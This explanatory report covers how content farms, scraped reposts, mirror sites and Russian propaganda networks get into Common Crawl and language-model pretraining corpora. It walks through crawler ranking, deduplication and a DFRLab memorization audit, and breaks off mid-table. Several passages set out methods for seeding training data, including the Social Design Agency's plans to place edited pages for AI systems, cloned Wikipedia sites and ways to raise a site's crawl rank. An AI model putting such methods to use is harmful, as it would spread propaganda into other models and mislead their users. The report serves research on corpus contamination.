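# How content farms and scraped reposts amplify fringe text in pretraining corpora

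## How web pages become training text

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Most of this learning happens in pretraining, when developers train the model on trillions of tokens of raw text, called the pretraining corpus. Web pages usually supply most of this text. Many web pages are copies, because aggregators, mirror sites and advertising-funded websites republish the same articles. As a result, a model can be trained on hundreds of copies of one text.

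Copying matters most for text that few people would otherwise read. A fringe article on one obscure page may appear in a model's training data once or not at all. If a few hundred sites carry it, its weight in the corpus depends on how easy it is to copy, not on how many people believe it. The size of this effect depends on how the crawler, filters and deduplication software handle the copies.

### The kinds of text involved

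A content farm is a website that publishes large volumes of cheap, copied or machine-written pages, usually for search traffic or advertising money. A scraped repost is a page whose main text someone copied, whole or nearly whole, from another site. Content farms carry many scraped reposts, but so do hobby blogs and forums. A republishing network is a group of sites, run by one owner, that republish the same sources in bulk.

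Fringe text advances positions far outside mainstream opinion or established fact. It includes fabricated propaganda claims and extremist text, which promotes hatred, violence or the destruction of others' rights. Researchers define extremism differently. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a training corpus using three definitions. The British government defines extremism as promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy others' rights, overturn liberal democracy, or create a climate in which others can do so. J.M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Alex Schmid lists traits of extremist movements, including intolerance, hostility to pluralism and a readiness to use political violence.

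Much of the evidence about copying concerns state propaganda and commercial spam, which are easier to study than extremist text. When a government scripts news for many outlets, researchers can search a corpus for copies of the originals. *State media control influences large language models*, a summary from the New York University research centre CSMaP, reports that more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in the open corpus CulturaX (1.64% of its Chinese documents) matched either scripted news or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Chinese Communist Party's study app. Extremist text has no comparable set of originals, so researchers have to classify pages one at a time and argue about borderline cases. Spam has been studied for a long time because search engines lose money and users to it.

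State news, spam and extremist text can all spread through bulk republication, and the same crawlers and filters handle them, so findings about one are a reasonable but imperfect guide to what could happen to another. State news agencies employ editors, and their prose resembles ordinary journalism. Spam often consists of keyword lists and sales copy that simple rules can catch. Extremist text ranges from polished essays to incoherent forum threads, and hosts may take it down. A filter that lets through nearly all state news might stop much of the spam and an unknown share of the extremist text.

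### The crawl

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. The largest free collection of crawled pages belongs to Common Crawl, a California nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 after leaving Google. Elbaz worried that Google's store of web data would give it a monopoly on innovation, and he wanted small companies and individual researchers to have similar material. Training language models became the archive's main use, though not its original purpose, after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, which drew more than 80% of its tokens from Common Crawl. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of the archive. The true number may be higher, since some developers disclosed too little to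 tell.

Common Crawl releases its archive in snapshots, roughly one a month. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot of 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts. About 768 million of the addresses were new to the archive, so the crawler had visited roughly 65% of the snapshot's addresses before. Each stored fetch of a page is called a capture, and one page can have dozens of captures across the years even if nobody has copied it.

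Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally takes a subset of each site's pages and favours sites that many others link to. It also skips sites whose owners block it through robots.txt, a standard file of instructions to crawlers. No later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched, as Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*.

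Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive. Its director explained in an interview for Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that researchers who want to measure hate speech in a particular country need the hateful pages, so classifying content is the user's job. The director said that language model developers should likewise intervene "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". This policy suits a general research archive, but it leaves the whole task of removing such pages to whoever builds a training corpus.

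Spam is the exception because networks of interlinked junk pages can trap a crawler. The organisation's director told Baack that a single network could fill 80% of a crawl, so staff now watch for these traps and intervene by hand. In 2011 the organisation was still unsure whether to remove spam, because people who build spam filters need examples.

Common Crawl also complies with removal requests made in good faith. According to its statement in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, its staff cannot edit published archive files without breaking their integrity, so they exclude the affected addresses from later crawls and hide them in the public indices. A page that disappeared from the web years ago can therefore remain in an old snapshot, where a corpus builder may still pick it up.

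### From archive to corpus

The raw archive is full of menus, error messages and gibberish, so developers filter it before training or use a version that somebody else has filtered. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents one such pipeline in unusual detail. FineWeb is an English corpus from the AI company Hugging Face, and its first release drew on 96 snapshots.

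The pipeline begins with text extraction. Common Crawl supplies both the HTML of each page and a plain-text version, but the plain text keeps too much menu text and other boilerplate. Penedo and colleagues therefore extracted the text from the HTML themselves, and small test models trained on the result did better than those trained on Common Crawl's version. Extraction also affects how easily software can detect duplicates later, because two sites that carry the same article surround it with different menus and advertisements, and any that remain make the copies harder to match.

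A small classifier then estimates the language of each page, and FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English. A first round of filtering removes pages from a blocklist of adult sites and pages that fail simple statistical rules on length, common words and repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these steps. None of these rules tests whether a page's claims are true or its politics are extreme.

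Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated FineWeb with MinHash, a method that finds near-duplicate pages by comparing short signatures of their text. They grouped similar pages into clusters and kept one page at random from each. They processed each snapshot separately because models trained on the result scored better than models trained on data deduplicated across all snapshots at once. This cut the corpus to 20 trillion tokens, and a second round of filters brought it to 15 trillion. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that FineWeb had grown past 18.5 trillion tokens by late 2026.

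Other corpora use similar steps with different rules. C4, which Google researchers made for an earlier generation of models, comes from a single snapshot. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines web pages with books, papers and code. Dolma also includes C4, so a page could in principle enter Dolma by two routes.

| Corpus | Web source | Main filters | What deduplication targets |
|---|---|---|---|
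| C4 | One snapshot from 2019 | Drops lines without closing punctuation, short pages, and any page with a word from a list of obscene terms | Repeated three-line passages |
| FineWeb | 96 snapshots at first release | Adult-site blocklist, statistical rules on length and repetition, most of C4's rules | Near-duplicate pages within each snapshot |
| Dolma (Common Crawl part) | Many snapshots | Rules from C4 and from DeepMind's MassiveText corpus, plus filters for toxic language | Repeated addresses, documents and paragraphs |

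Many newer corpora also use a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by how closely they resemble examples chosen as good. The main web source for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute, consists of the top-scoring tenth of pages.

Mixing determines how much of each source the model sees. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl pages. The rest come from scientific documents, code and other material. The mix repeats web pages with high quality scores, so some pages that pass filtering can have more weight in training than others.

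Developers then train the model on the mix, often in only one pass. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model made one pass over its data, the 13-billion model 1.2 passes and the 32-billion model 1.5. Training of the larger Olmo 3 model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, just under one full pass.

Such detail exists only for open corpora. Several leading companies run their own crawlers and publish little about what they keep. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* uses CulturaX because nobody outside the companies can inspect the commercial corpora directly. Most measurements of copied text therefore describe public datasets, and applying them to a commercial chatbot requires a further inference.

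### Counting exposures

The steps of the pipeline combine into a simple account of how often a model meets a given text:

**exposure count = the sum, over all copies of the text, of (captures × chance of survival × times sampled in training)**

In this formula, a copy is one page that carries the text. Captures are the number of times the crawler stored that page in the snapshots the corpus builder used. The chance of survival is the probability that a capture gets through both filtering and deduplication. Times sampled is the number of times training draws on a surviving document, including any deliberate repetition in the mix. The formula is a way to keep track of these factors, not a published result. It gives an expected number, and the actual count for a particular text may differ widely.

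Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 sites carry the same article and the crawler captures every copy in each of four snapshots. Each capture has an even chance of passing the filters, and the model trains for one pass. Without deduplication, the article is expected to appear 300 × 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 600 times in training. If the builder deduplicates within each snapshot before filtering, and the software matches all 300 copies as one text, only one capture per snapshot remains and the expected count falls to two. If the sites have altered the article enough to split the copies into 30 clusters, one capture per cluster remains in each snapshot and the expected count is 60.

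The copies' chances of survival are not independent. Under deduplication, each additional copy in a cluster lowers the odds for the others, so one copy's chance can't be calculated without knowing how many others there are. By contrast, a filter that uses only the text will give nearly the same result for nearly identical pages, so 300 copies tend to pass or fail together. In the example without deduplication, the likely results are then close to 1,200 exposures or close to none, and 600 is the average of the two. Adding up the copies is still valid as long as each copy's chance already accounts for the others.

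An average survival rate is a poor guide to heavily copied text. About 42% of the tokens that passed FineWeb's first filters reached the final corpus. Deduplication does not remove an article with no near-duplicates. If a snapshot contains 300 recognised copies of an article, each copy has less than a 1% chance of being the one kept, but the text is almost certain to survive that step. FineWeb deduplicates each of its 96 snapshots separately, so the same text can appear up to 96 times.

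### Prevalence and copy count

Studies of harmful text in corpora usually report prevalence, the share of documents of a given kind. Copy count is the number of documents that carry the same text. If one corpus of two million documents contains 1,000 different extremist pages, and another of the same size contains 1,000 copies of a single extremist page, the prevalence is 1 in 2,000 in both.

A model might learn different things from a corpus with a thousand different extremist pages than from a corpus with one extremist page copied many times. The first corpus probably contains several ideologies that partly contradict each other, and a model could pick up a general style or outlook from the varied wording. The second repeats one sequence of words, which makes the model more likely to recite it. The two also need different remedies, because perfect deduplication would reduce the second corpus's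 extremist content to one page but remove none of the first's.

Nikolaev and Mattheis also estimated that roughly 1 in 2,000 documents in Dolma contain extremist narratives or hate speech. They used a random sample of 200,000 documents, which is a sensible way to estimate prevalence but reveals almost nothing about copying. Dolma holds about five billion documents besides code, so the sample included one in 25,000. A page with 1,000 copies in the corpus would have about a 4% chance of appearing in the sample and less than a 0.1% chance of appearing twice. For a text to appear twice on average, it would need about 50,000 copies. To find out whether copying has inflated a particular text's presence, researchers would have to search the whole corpus for that text or compare the corpus's documents with one another.

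## How one text comes to sit on hundreds of websites

Copying a web page costs almost nothing, so the number of copies depends mainly on how many site owners have a use for the text. They need not agree with it or even read it. Some need pages for advertisements, while others want to get around a ban or make a single source look like many.

Very little research on this kind of copying existed before *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018). Much of the later evidence concerns RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly called Russia Today. After the European Union suspended access to RT in March 2022, following Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, researchers began to look for its articles on other sites. RT suits such research because researchers can compare each suspected copy with the original on RT's own website.

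### Who copies, and why

A content farm earns a little money each time a visitor sees an ad, so its owner gains from having many pages. Scraping other sites is a cheap way to get them.

Aggregators collect items from many publishers. Some show only a headline or the opening paragraphs and link to the original, so they add little text to the web. For *RT Articles are Finding their Way to European Audiences*, Balint, Arcostanzo and colleagues (2022) searched Google for the titles of 66 RT articles about Ukrainian refugees. They found 46 of these partial aggregators and 112 other sites that had copied whole articles. One organisation had registered seven of the 112.

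Fake local news sites use the name and look of a local newspaper. They mix local stories with copied world news, which fills the page and gains credibility from its surroundings.

A mirror is a complete copy of a website at a different address. Mirrors help sites evade bans because a block on one domain name does not affect another. Balint and colleagues found 12 alternative domains that led to RT's own servers, and five mirrors on servers they could not attribute to RT. *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that RT's parent company registered one English-language alternative three days after the EU ban.

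Operators of political networks republish text to spread a message further, and they may not care whether the sites make money. Other site owners copy political text because they agree with it.

Outsiders can't easily tell why a site reposts articles. Schafer and colleagues looked briefly at how the sites carrying RT articles made money. Fewer than half had any way to earn revenue, and fewer still seemed to have enough traffic for a sizable profit. Advertising therefore can't explain all of this copying, but the remaining owners may not have acted from conviction either. Some may have neglected sites where software keeps posting.

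### From source article to repost

A site can copy articles automatically through RSS feeds, the machine-readable lists of latest items that many publishers offer. Software can republish each item as it arrives. Shafaqna, a Shia Muslim news aggregator that Schafer and colleagues examined, relies on such feeds to supply more than 100 subdomains aimed at over 65 countries. If a publisher offers no feed, a scraper can download the page and extract the text.

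Sites that repost articles often remove the credit to the original publisher. Without it, neither a reader nor a filter can identify the source from the text alone. Azerbaycan24, a site based in Azerbaijan, tends to cite RT only at the very end of an article. The San Francisco Telegraph replaced the credit with its own byline. Kigali Daily News, which presents itself as Rwandan, attributed its RT articles about the war in Ukraine to a reporter whose portrait is available from stock photo sites.

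Some copiers also change the wording. Schafer and colleagues describe a network of more than 150 fake local American sites, now offline, where software had apparently replaced words with rough synonyms. In one RT article, "classified materials" became "delicate supplies". The altered article ran on both a Little Rock site and an Albuquerque site, under different invented authors, so even the rewritten version was duplicated. Language models can now do this rewriting without the odd synonyms that gave the older software away.

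A translated repost makes the same claims as the original but shares almost no sequences of words with it, so it doesn't add to the original's copy count. Training on both versions still exposes a model to the same claims twice.

Copiers also copy each other. Some of the RT articles that Schafer and colleagues found on the website of David Icke, a British conspiracy theorist, had first been copied by Infowars, the American conspiracy site owned by Alex Jones. Removing the original or blocking RT's domain would leave both copies in place.

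### The Information Laundromat study

Schafer and colleagues used the Information Laundromat, an open-source tool that finds similar text on different websites, to measure how widely RT articles had spread. They had built the tool at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, with the University of Amsterdam and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD).

They started with 1,547 English-language RT articles from 2023: all 490 opinion pieces that RT published that year, 497 articles with "Zelensky" in the headline and 560 with "NATO". They chose opinion pieces because these are longer and more distinctive than news reports, which reduces false matches, and because a surviving byline is good evidence that a copy came from RT.

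The tool searched for each article on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo, in the GDELT world news database, and with a plagiarism checker. The researchers ran the searches as if from the United States and from Belgium, to see whether the EU ban made a difference. The searches returned more than 60,000 links on 3,600 domains, many of them to pages that only resembled an RT article.

To remove these, the researchers scored each result with gestalt string matching. In its standard form, this method finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then looks for further shared runs on either side of it. The score is:

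**similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts**

Identical texts score 100%, but other text on the page lowers the score. Suppose a site posts an exact copy of a 6,000-character article and adds 4,000 characters of menus and sidebars. The score is then 2 × 6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 10,000), or 75%.

The researchers therefore combined the score with the number of links from each domain. They dropped every domain whose links had an average score below 60%. A domain that averaged between 60% and 70% needed at least three links to stay, and one between 70% and 80% needed at least two. At 80% or above, one link was enough. The site in the example would have stayed only if they had found a second RT article there. They removed five false matches by hand, all caused by one short item about Finland joining NATO, which left 386 domains. They estimated that a fuller manual check would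 remove at most about 20 more.

The 386 domains shared 1,547 RT articles among them, so the domain count does not show how many sites carried each article. The opinion pieces led to 2,312 links on 239 domains, or about 4.7 links per article. The articles about Zelensky and NATO averaged about 2.4 each. These averages are probably too low, because the tool read only the first 40 results from each search engine and tended to miss translations and heavily altered copies. Search engines may also rank copied pages lower. Even so, the typical article had a handful of findable copies, and the study does not show how many the most copied article had.

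The copying was also uneven. About 31% of the domains appeared five or more times, while three sites (Azerbaycan24, Pressbee and The Press United) together supplied 1,451 links. At least 88 of the domains were aggregators. Roughly a quarter of the domains with more than 25 links were social media, video or blogging platforms. Reddit ranked fourth despite its ban on links to RT, because users linked to mirrors and reposts instead. YouTube had more than a hundred videos in which a synthetic voice read RT articles. The remaining sites included Iranian and Cambodian state-backed media, a Texan Christian ministry, and a men's interest site that ran RT's world news beside posts on grilling and cars.

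New operators appear to have repurposed the domains of four mirrors, probably after the earlier owners let the registrations lapse. One domain had belonged to a seller of women's formal wear and another to a payment processor. Each site now had a Chinese-language lottery homepage and copies of RT pages deeper in the site, with no links between the two. Schafer and colleagues suspected a scheme to influence search rankings, which would make the Russian propaganda little more than filler.

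A single company can multiply an article across many websites. The Big News Network, incorporated in the United Arab Emirates with offices in Australia, runs hundreds of sites that pose as local, national or regional newspapers. One of them, the Irish Sun, takes its name from a defunct Dublin paper and describes its subject as Irish national news. The network's main site was the eleventh most observed domain in the study. The Alliance for Securing Democracy had earlier found that the network was the largest single source of RT content in British search results. Its sites generally credit RT, unlike the San Francisco Telegraph. They also carry Chinese state media, and their copies have ranked near the top of searches about Xinjiang, the region where China is accused of interning Uyghurs. Because the network republishes both governments' output, it seems to be run as a syndication business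 rather than out of loyalty to either government.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network exists to spread pro-Kremlin text. It republishes posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, and produces no original content. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea.

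CheckFirst, a company that tracks the Pravda network, rebuilt its data in the autumn of 2026 from the archives of every site. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports 15,046,455 articles between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages. The English-language hub had 2.4 million, and the Spanish, French, German and US editions had between 0.8 and 1.1 million each. Telegram channels were the most copied sources, followed by the Russian news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti.

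The network published around 18,000 articles a day in the month before the count, and 28,497 on its busiest day, 15 May 2025. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, with little visible effect. The network's totals average about 18,600 articles a day for 2025 and 17,300 for the first ten months of 2026.

The figure of 15 million is a count of published articles, and nobody can calculate the average number of copies per post from it without knowing how many distinct posts there were. The network's main sources are Russian and it publishes in 47 languages, so it must translate much of what it copies. A single TASS report could therefore appear as dozens of articles that no text-matching tool would group together. Researchers have found some of the network's pages in Common Crawl and have found chatbots citing others.

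### The Social Design Agency's plans

Leaked files from another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency, describe plans to build reference sites that search engines and chatbots would treat as sources. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have sanctioned the Moscow firm for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026 for the Bloomberg News article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. European officials and researchers told them the files appeared genuine.

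One planning document lists 200,000 web pages already created for a project aimed at Germany. The monthly targets included editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Outsiders cannot train a commercial model, so "train" probably means placing text where AI systems will find it. The document does not name the websites, and the agency had good reason to impress its funders. In another internal report, the agency estimated that a hoax about the Ukrainian president's mother and a Dubai apartment could have reached 86 million views. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* notes that the figure could not be independently verified.

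The evidence for the agency's infrastructure is stronger. Baker and Bengani used historical domain records to confirm 42 websites that appeared in screenshots of the operation's publishing system. Almost all had shared one internet address based in Russia.

The agency also planned to clone Wikipedia for Armenian readers and insert its own narratives into the most-read pages. Baker and Bengani found three sites, created in January 2026, with pages copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. On one site, an article about the Armenian diaspora no longer mentioned the dissolution of the Soviet Union. Nearly all the text on such a site can be ordinary Wikipedia prose, which makes the altered passages hard to spot. Another site posed as a think tank and published altered versions of real research papers, with conclusions that were not in the originals.

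The hosting provider suspended the three Armenian sites in June. A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such copies could last without many editors to keep them current. Outdated copies would probably have few regular readers, but a crawler can archive a page in a single visit.

### AI-written content farms

Content farms can now use language models to write pages instead of scraping them. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. It counts a site as an AI content farm if the site publishes a substantial amount of AI-written text, doesn't clearly disclose this, and looks to an average reader like the work of human journalists.

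Most such farms seek advertising money, but NewsGuard linked 358 of them to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers. State media can also spread a farm's text, as Russian state media did with one farm's invented story that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine.

NewsGuard's list covers only news and information sites. Wider estimates differ because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of all crawlable pages, old and new, and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counted English pages flagged by one of the same detectors but did not correct for its errors, which may explain part of the gap between the two results. *The Impact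 of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled only newly published websites, and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite, covered only new articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) counted whole sites and is the closest of these studies to a census of content farms.

| Study | What it counts | Result |
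|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawlable pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% contain AI-generated or AI-edited text |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% overall, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% AI-generated or AI-assisted |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | About 50% mainly AI-generated |
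| He and colleagues | English sites first archived in early 2025 | 25.0% consist mostly of machine text |

The last figure was 2.0% for sites first archived in late 2022. It later rose, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026, but the drop may reflect weaker detection. When He and colleagues built test sites with nine models released in 2026, their detector missed every site from five of the models. They treat all their figures as lower bounds.

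Plumbers and clinics also fill their websites with AI text, so a site of mostly machine text is not necessarily a content farm. Shared ownership is the clearest sign of one. Among sites that used Google's AdSense advertising service, 17.3% of the machine-written ones shared an account with another site in the sample, compared with 8.8% of the rest. The largest group sharing an account had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every post to one invented author. Another group, of 32 near-identical sites, carried no advertisements but linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network through which websites pay for links to raise their search rankings.

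None of these studies measured how much AI-written text is reworded from someone else's article. A detector can estimate whether a machine wrote a page, but not whether the page rewords an existing article. The number of scraped reposts that now pass as new writing is therefore unknown.

### Extremist mirrors and reposts

There is much less evidence on extremist text. Researchers have mapped extremist movements' websites in some detail, but have mostly counted sites, channels and visits. Tech Against Terrorism's *The Threat of Terrorist and Violent Extremist-Operated Websites* (2022) lists 198 domains from across the ideological spectrum. A sample of 33 drew 1.54 million visits a month. Tech Against Terrorism's later *Terrorist-operated websites* reports that the organisation had found more than 300 sites since 2021, and that many reappeared after takedowns.

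Between December 2020 and June 2021, Islamic State relied mainly on one central Arabic site linked to many smaller sites, blogs and file-sharing services, according to *The virtual “Caliphate” strikes back?*. Al-Qaeda's network was more decentralised. Lakomy (2024) found that most of its key domains stayed active through the second half of 2023, under the same or changed addresses. Mirroring sometimes fails. ISD's *From message boards to TikTok* describes a half-hearted attempt by Islamic State supporters to rebuild its sites on the dark web, where governments and hackers soon shut them down too.

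None of these studies counts how many sites carry the same manifesto or essay, and the total number of sites is a poor substitute because different sites may hold different texts. Some of the material is audio or video, which would not enter a text corpus. When a site moves after a takedown, its copies may be online only one at a time, so a search of the live web would find only the latest.

It is easier to document what extremist sites copy than to find where their own text is copied. Schafer and colleagues found articles from RT, a state propaganda outlet, on Infowars, sites connected with the QAnon conspiracy movement, an alternative domain of the neo-Nazi Daily Stormer, and a site that promotes Holocaust denial. The study did not trace where these sites' own writing went.

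## Which copies the crawler collects

Common Crawl finds links to far more pages than it can fetch, so it collects some copies of an article and misses others. Its selection depends on how the crawler gets their addresses and how well other sites link to their domains. A domain is a name that an owner registers, such as example.com, and a host is one named part of it, such as news.example.com.

### How the crawler finds and selects pages

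Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, lists the sources of the crawler's page addresses in his lecture slides *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023). About 4 billion are a sample of the links found in the previous crawl. Another 1.5 billion come from a quick side crawl that starts from the home pages of some 40 million hosts. A further 4 billion come from sitemaps, files in which site owners list their pages for crawlers. A sitemap lets a site submit all its articles even if nobody links to them.

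The pages in one snapshot link to more than 25 billion different addresses, but the crawler fetches only about 3 billion pages. Common Crawl therefore caps the number of addresses from each domain according to the domain's rank. In 2022 the cap was 35 million for a top-ranked domain and 1,000 for a domain that ranked below 64 million or was new to the crawler.

To choose pages within these caps, the software scores each address. Nagel explained the calculation in a mailing-list thread, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Thrush, 2022). The score starts from the page's ranking, rises with each day since the last fetch, and falls with each day since the crawler last saw a link to the page. Pages that returned an error lose points. The crawler takes the highest-scoring addresses until a domain reaches its cap, so a small number of highly ranked pages enter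 almost every snapshot.

The crawler can store the same article from many sites. The software flags duplicates by comparing page signatures, but it has to fetch a page before it can compute its signature. It fetches each address only once per snapshot, apart from some redirects, but copies of an article at different addresses are separate candidates for fetching. In the thread *Mixture of questions* (Stegrell, 2023), Nagel estimated that repeated addresses make up about 0.5% of a crawl.

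### Harmonic centrality

Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from all the others. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define the score of a site x as:

**H(x) = the sum, over all other sites y, of 1 ÷ d(y, x)**

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. The formula on Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* page measures distance from x to the other sites, but the page refers readers to Boldi and Vigna for details. The direction matters because site owners control their own outgoing links and could easily inflate a score based on them.

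Suppose that the web has four sites. A links to B, B links to C, and D, a fringe site, also links to C.

| Site | Paths into the site | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 |
| B | A in one step | 1 |
| C | B and D in one step, A in two | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 |
| D | None | 0 |

If A adds a link to D, D's score rises to 1. If C adds the link instead, D's score rises to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, because B can now reach D in two steps and A in three. A link from a well-connected site raises the score more because many paths already lead to that site.

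The formula contains only distances, so a critical link counts as much as an approving one. ISD's *Link by link* found links to the Pravda network on news sites, university websites and personal blogs, among others. Some of these pages explicitly refuted the network's claims, but their links could still raise its rank.

### What a link farm can gain

A link farm is a group of websites whose owner built them to link to each other or to a chosen target. Boldi and Vigna prove that under harmonic centrality a new link always raises the score of the site it points to. A farm of 1,000 new domains that all link to one target adds 1,000 to the target's score. If the domains all link to each other, each gains 999.

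These gains are small compared with the scores of ordinary well-linked sites. In Common Crawl's graph for May to July 2026, the largest group of domains that can all reach each other had 30.0 million members. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them can reach a certain popular site in three steps. A link from that site to the target would place the target four steps from each domain and add about 30 million × 1/4, or 7.5 million, to the target's score. The farm of 1,000 domains would add less than a thousandth of that.

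A farm's owner would therefore do better to get one link from a popular site. Burns (2026), who works for Common Crawl, similarly tells marketers in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* that a link from a site deep in the web's core could help more than dozens from isolated sites. Marketers already track the ranks with a free tool that covers about 18 million domains, and a propagandist could use it too.

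Some evidence suggests that harmonic centrality resists spam better than older measures. *BUbiNG* (2016) ranked the hosts in three large crawls. Spam and service sites made up almost all the top results by number of incoming links and most of the top results by PageRank, which counts a link for more if it comes from an important page. Harmonic centrality brought up sites of interest instead. It can still be manipulated, since *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) proves that any ranking without a set of trusted sites has zero spam resistance under the paper's formal definition.

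A republishing network may not need a high rank, because placing 300 copies of an article takes only one page from each of 300 domains. Under the 2022 caps, 300 domains at the bottom of the ranking could together supply up to 300,000 addresses for one snapshot. A high rank matters more for getting a large archive collected from a single site.

### The spam clusters of 2017

Common Crawl's link graph for August to October 2017 had 5.1 billion hosts, possibly half or more of which belonged to clusters of link spam, according to *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017* (Nagel, 2017). Nagel identified 300,000 spam domains with an average of 7,500 hosts each. These domains made up a much smaller share of the pages the crawler fetched in October than of the hosts in the graph.

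| What Nagel counted | On identified spam domains | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts in the link graph | 2.25 billion | 5.1 billion | 44% |
| Domains crawled in October | 70,000 | 26 million | 0.3% |
| HTML pages crawled in October | 56 million | 3.6 billion | 1.6% |

The shares differ so much because the graph includes hosts that the crawler never visited and knew only from links. An owner can create thousands of hosts under one domain at almost no cost. An estimate of spam in the archive based on the link graph would have been wrong by a factor of nearly 30. Still, 56 million pages is a large number, and it covers only the domains Nagel had identified.

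Common Crawl then began to penalise pages from these domains and to limit the number of hosts it visits under each one. It also looks for new clusters by multiplying each domain's rank by its number of known subdomains. In Nagel's example, which uses data from 2021, a domain ranked 34-millionth had nearly a million subdomains, which gave it the highest product in the graph. Blogspot, a legitimate blogging service, had over five million subdomains but ranked 24th, so its product was hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

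The rule targets clusters that waste the crawler's time by requiring a separate address lookup and robots.txt request for every new host. A content farm with one host per domain would not stand out. Nagel also accepts in the slides that some spam will remain in the archive, since "spam is part of the web".

### The DFRLab audit

In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of state propaganda in Common Crawl. DFRLab searched the archive's index and tested whether a language model could recite what the searches found.

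The English-language site of the Pravda network had 37 articles in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, and suspects that the domain had also become more valuable to the crawler. The 2022 caps support that suspicion, because a domain with the lowest cap could have supplied only about 12,000 addresses over a dozen monthly snapshots. Unless Common Crawl has since raised that cap, the domain had probably risen in the ranking, though DFRLab does not report its rank.

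The forty thousand Pravda articles are a tiny part of the archive. Even if all of them were in a single snapshot, that of November 2025, they would make up fewer than two in every 100,000 of its 2.29 billion pages (Vaughan, 2025, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*). The site's sitemap also grew much faster than the number of archived pages, so the crawler was not keeping up with the site's output.

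DFRLab tested for memorization with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. A base model has not been trained to act as a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

| Text | Presence in Common Crawl | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on "biolabs", January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Model reproduced it almost word for word |
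| Reliable Recent News | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No reproduction |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without article text | No reproduction |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Pages with full text | Model reproduced one almost word for word, and contact details from others |
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |

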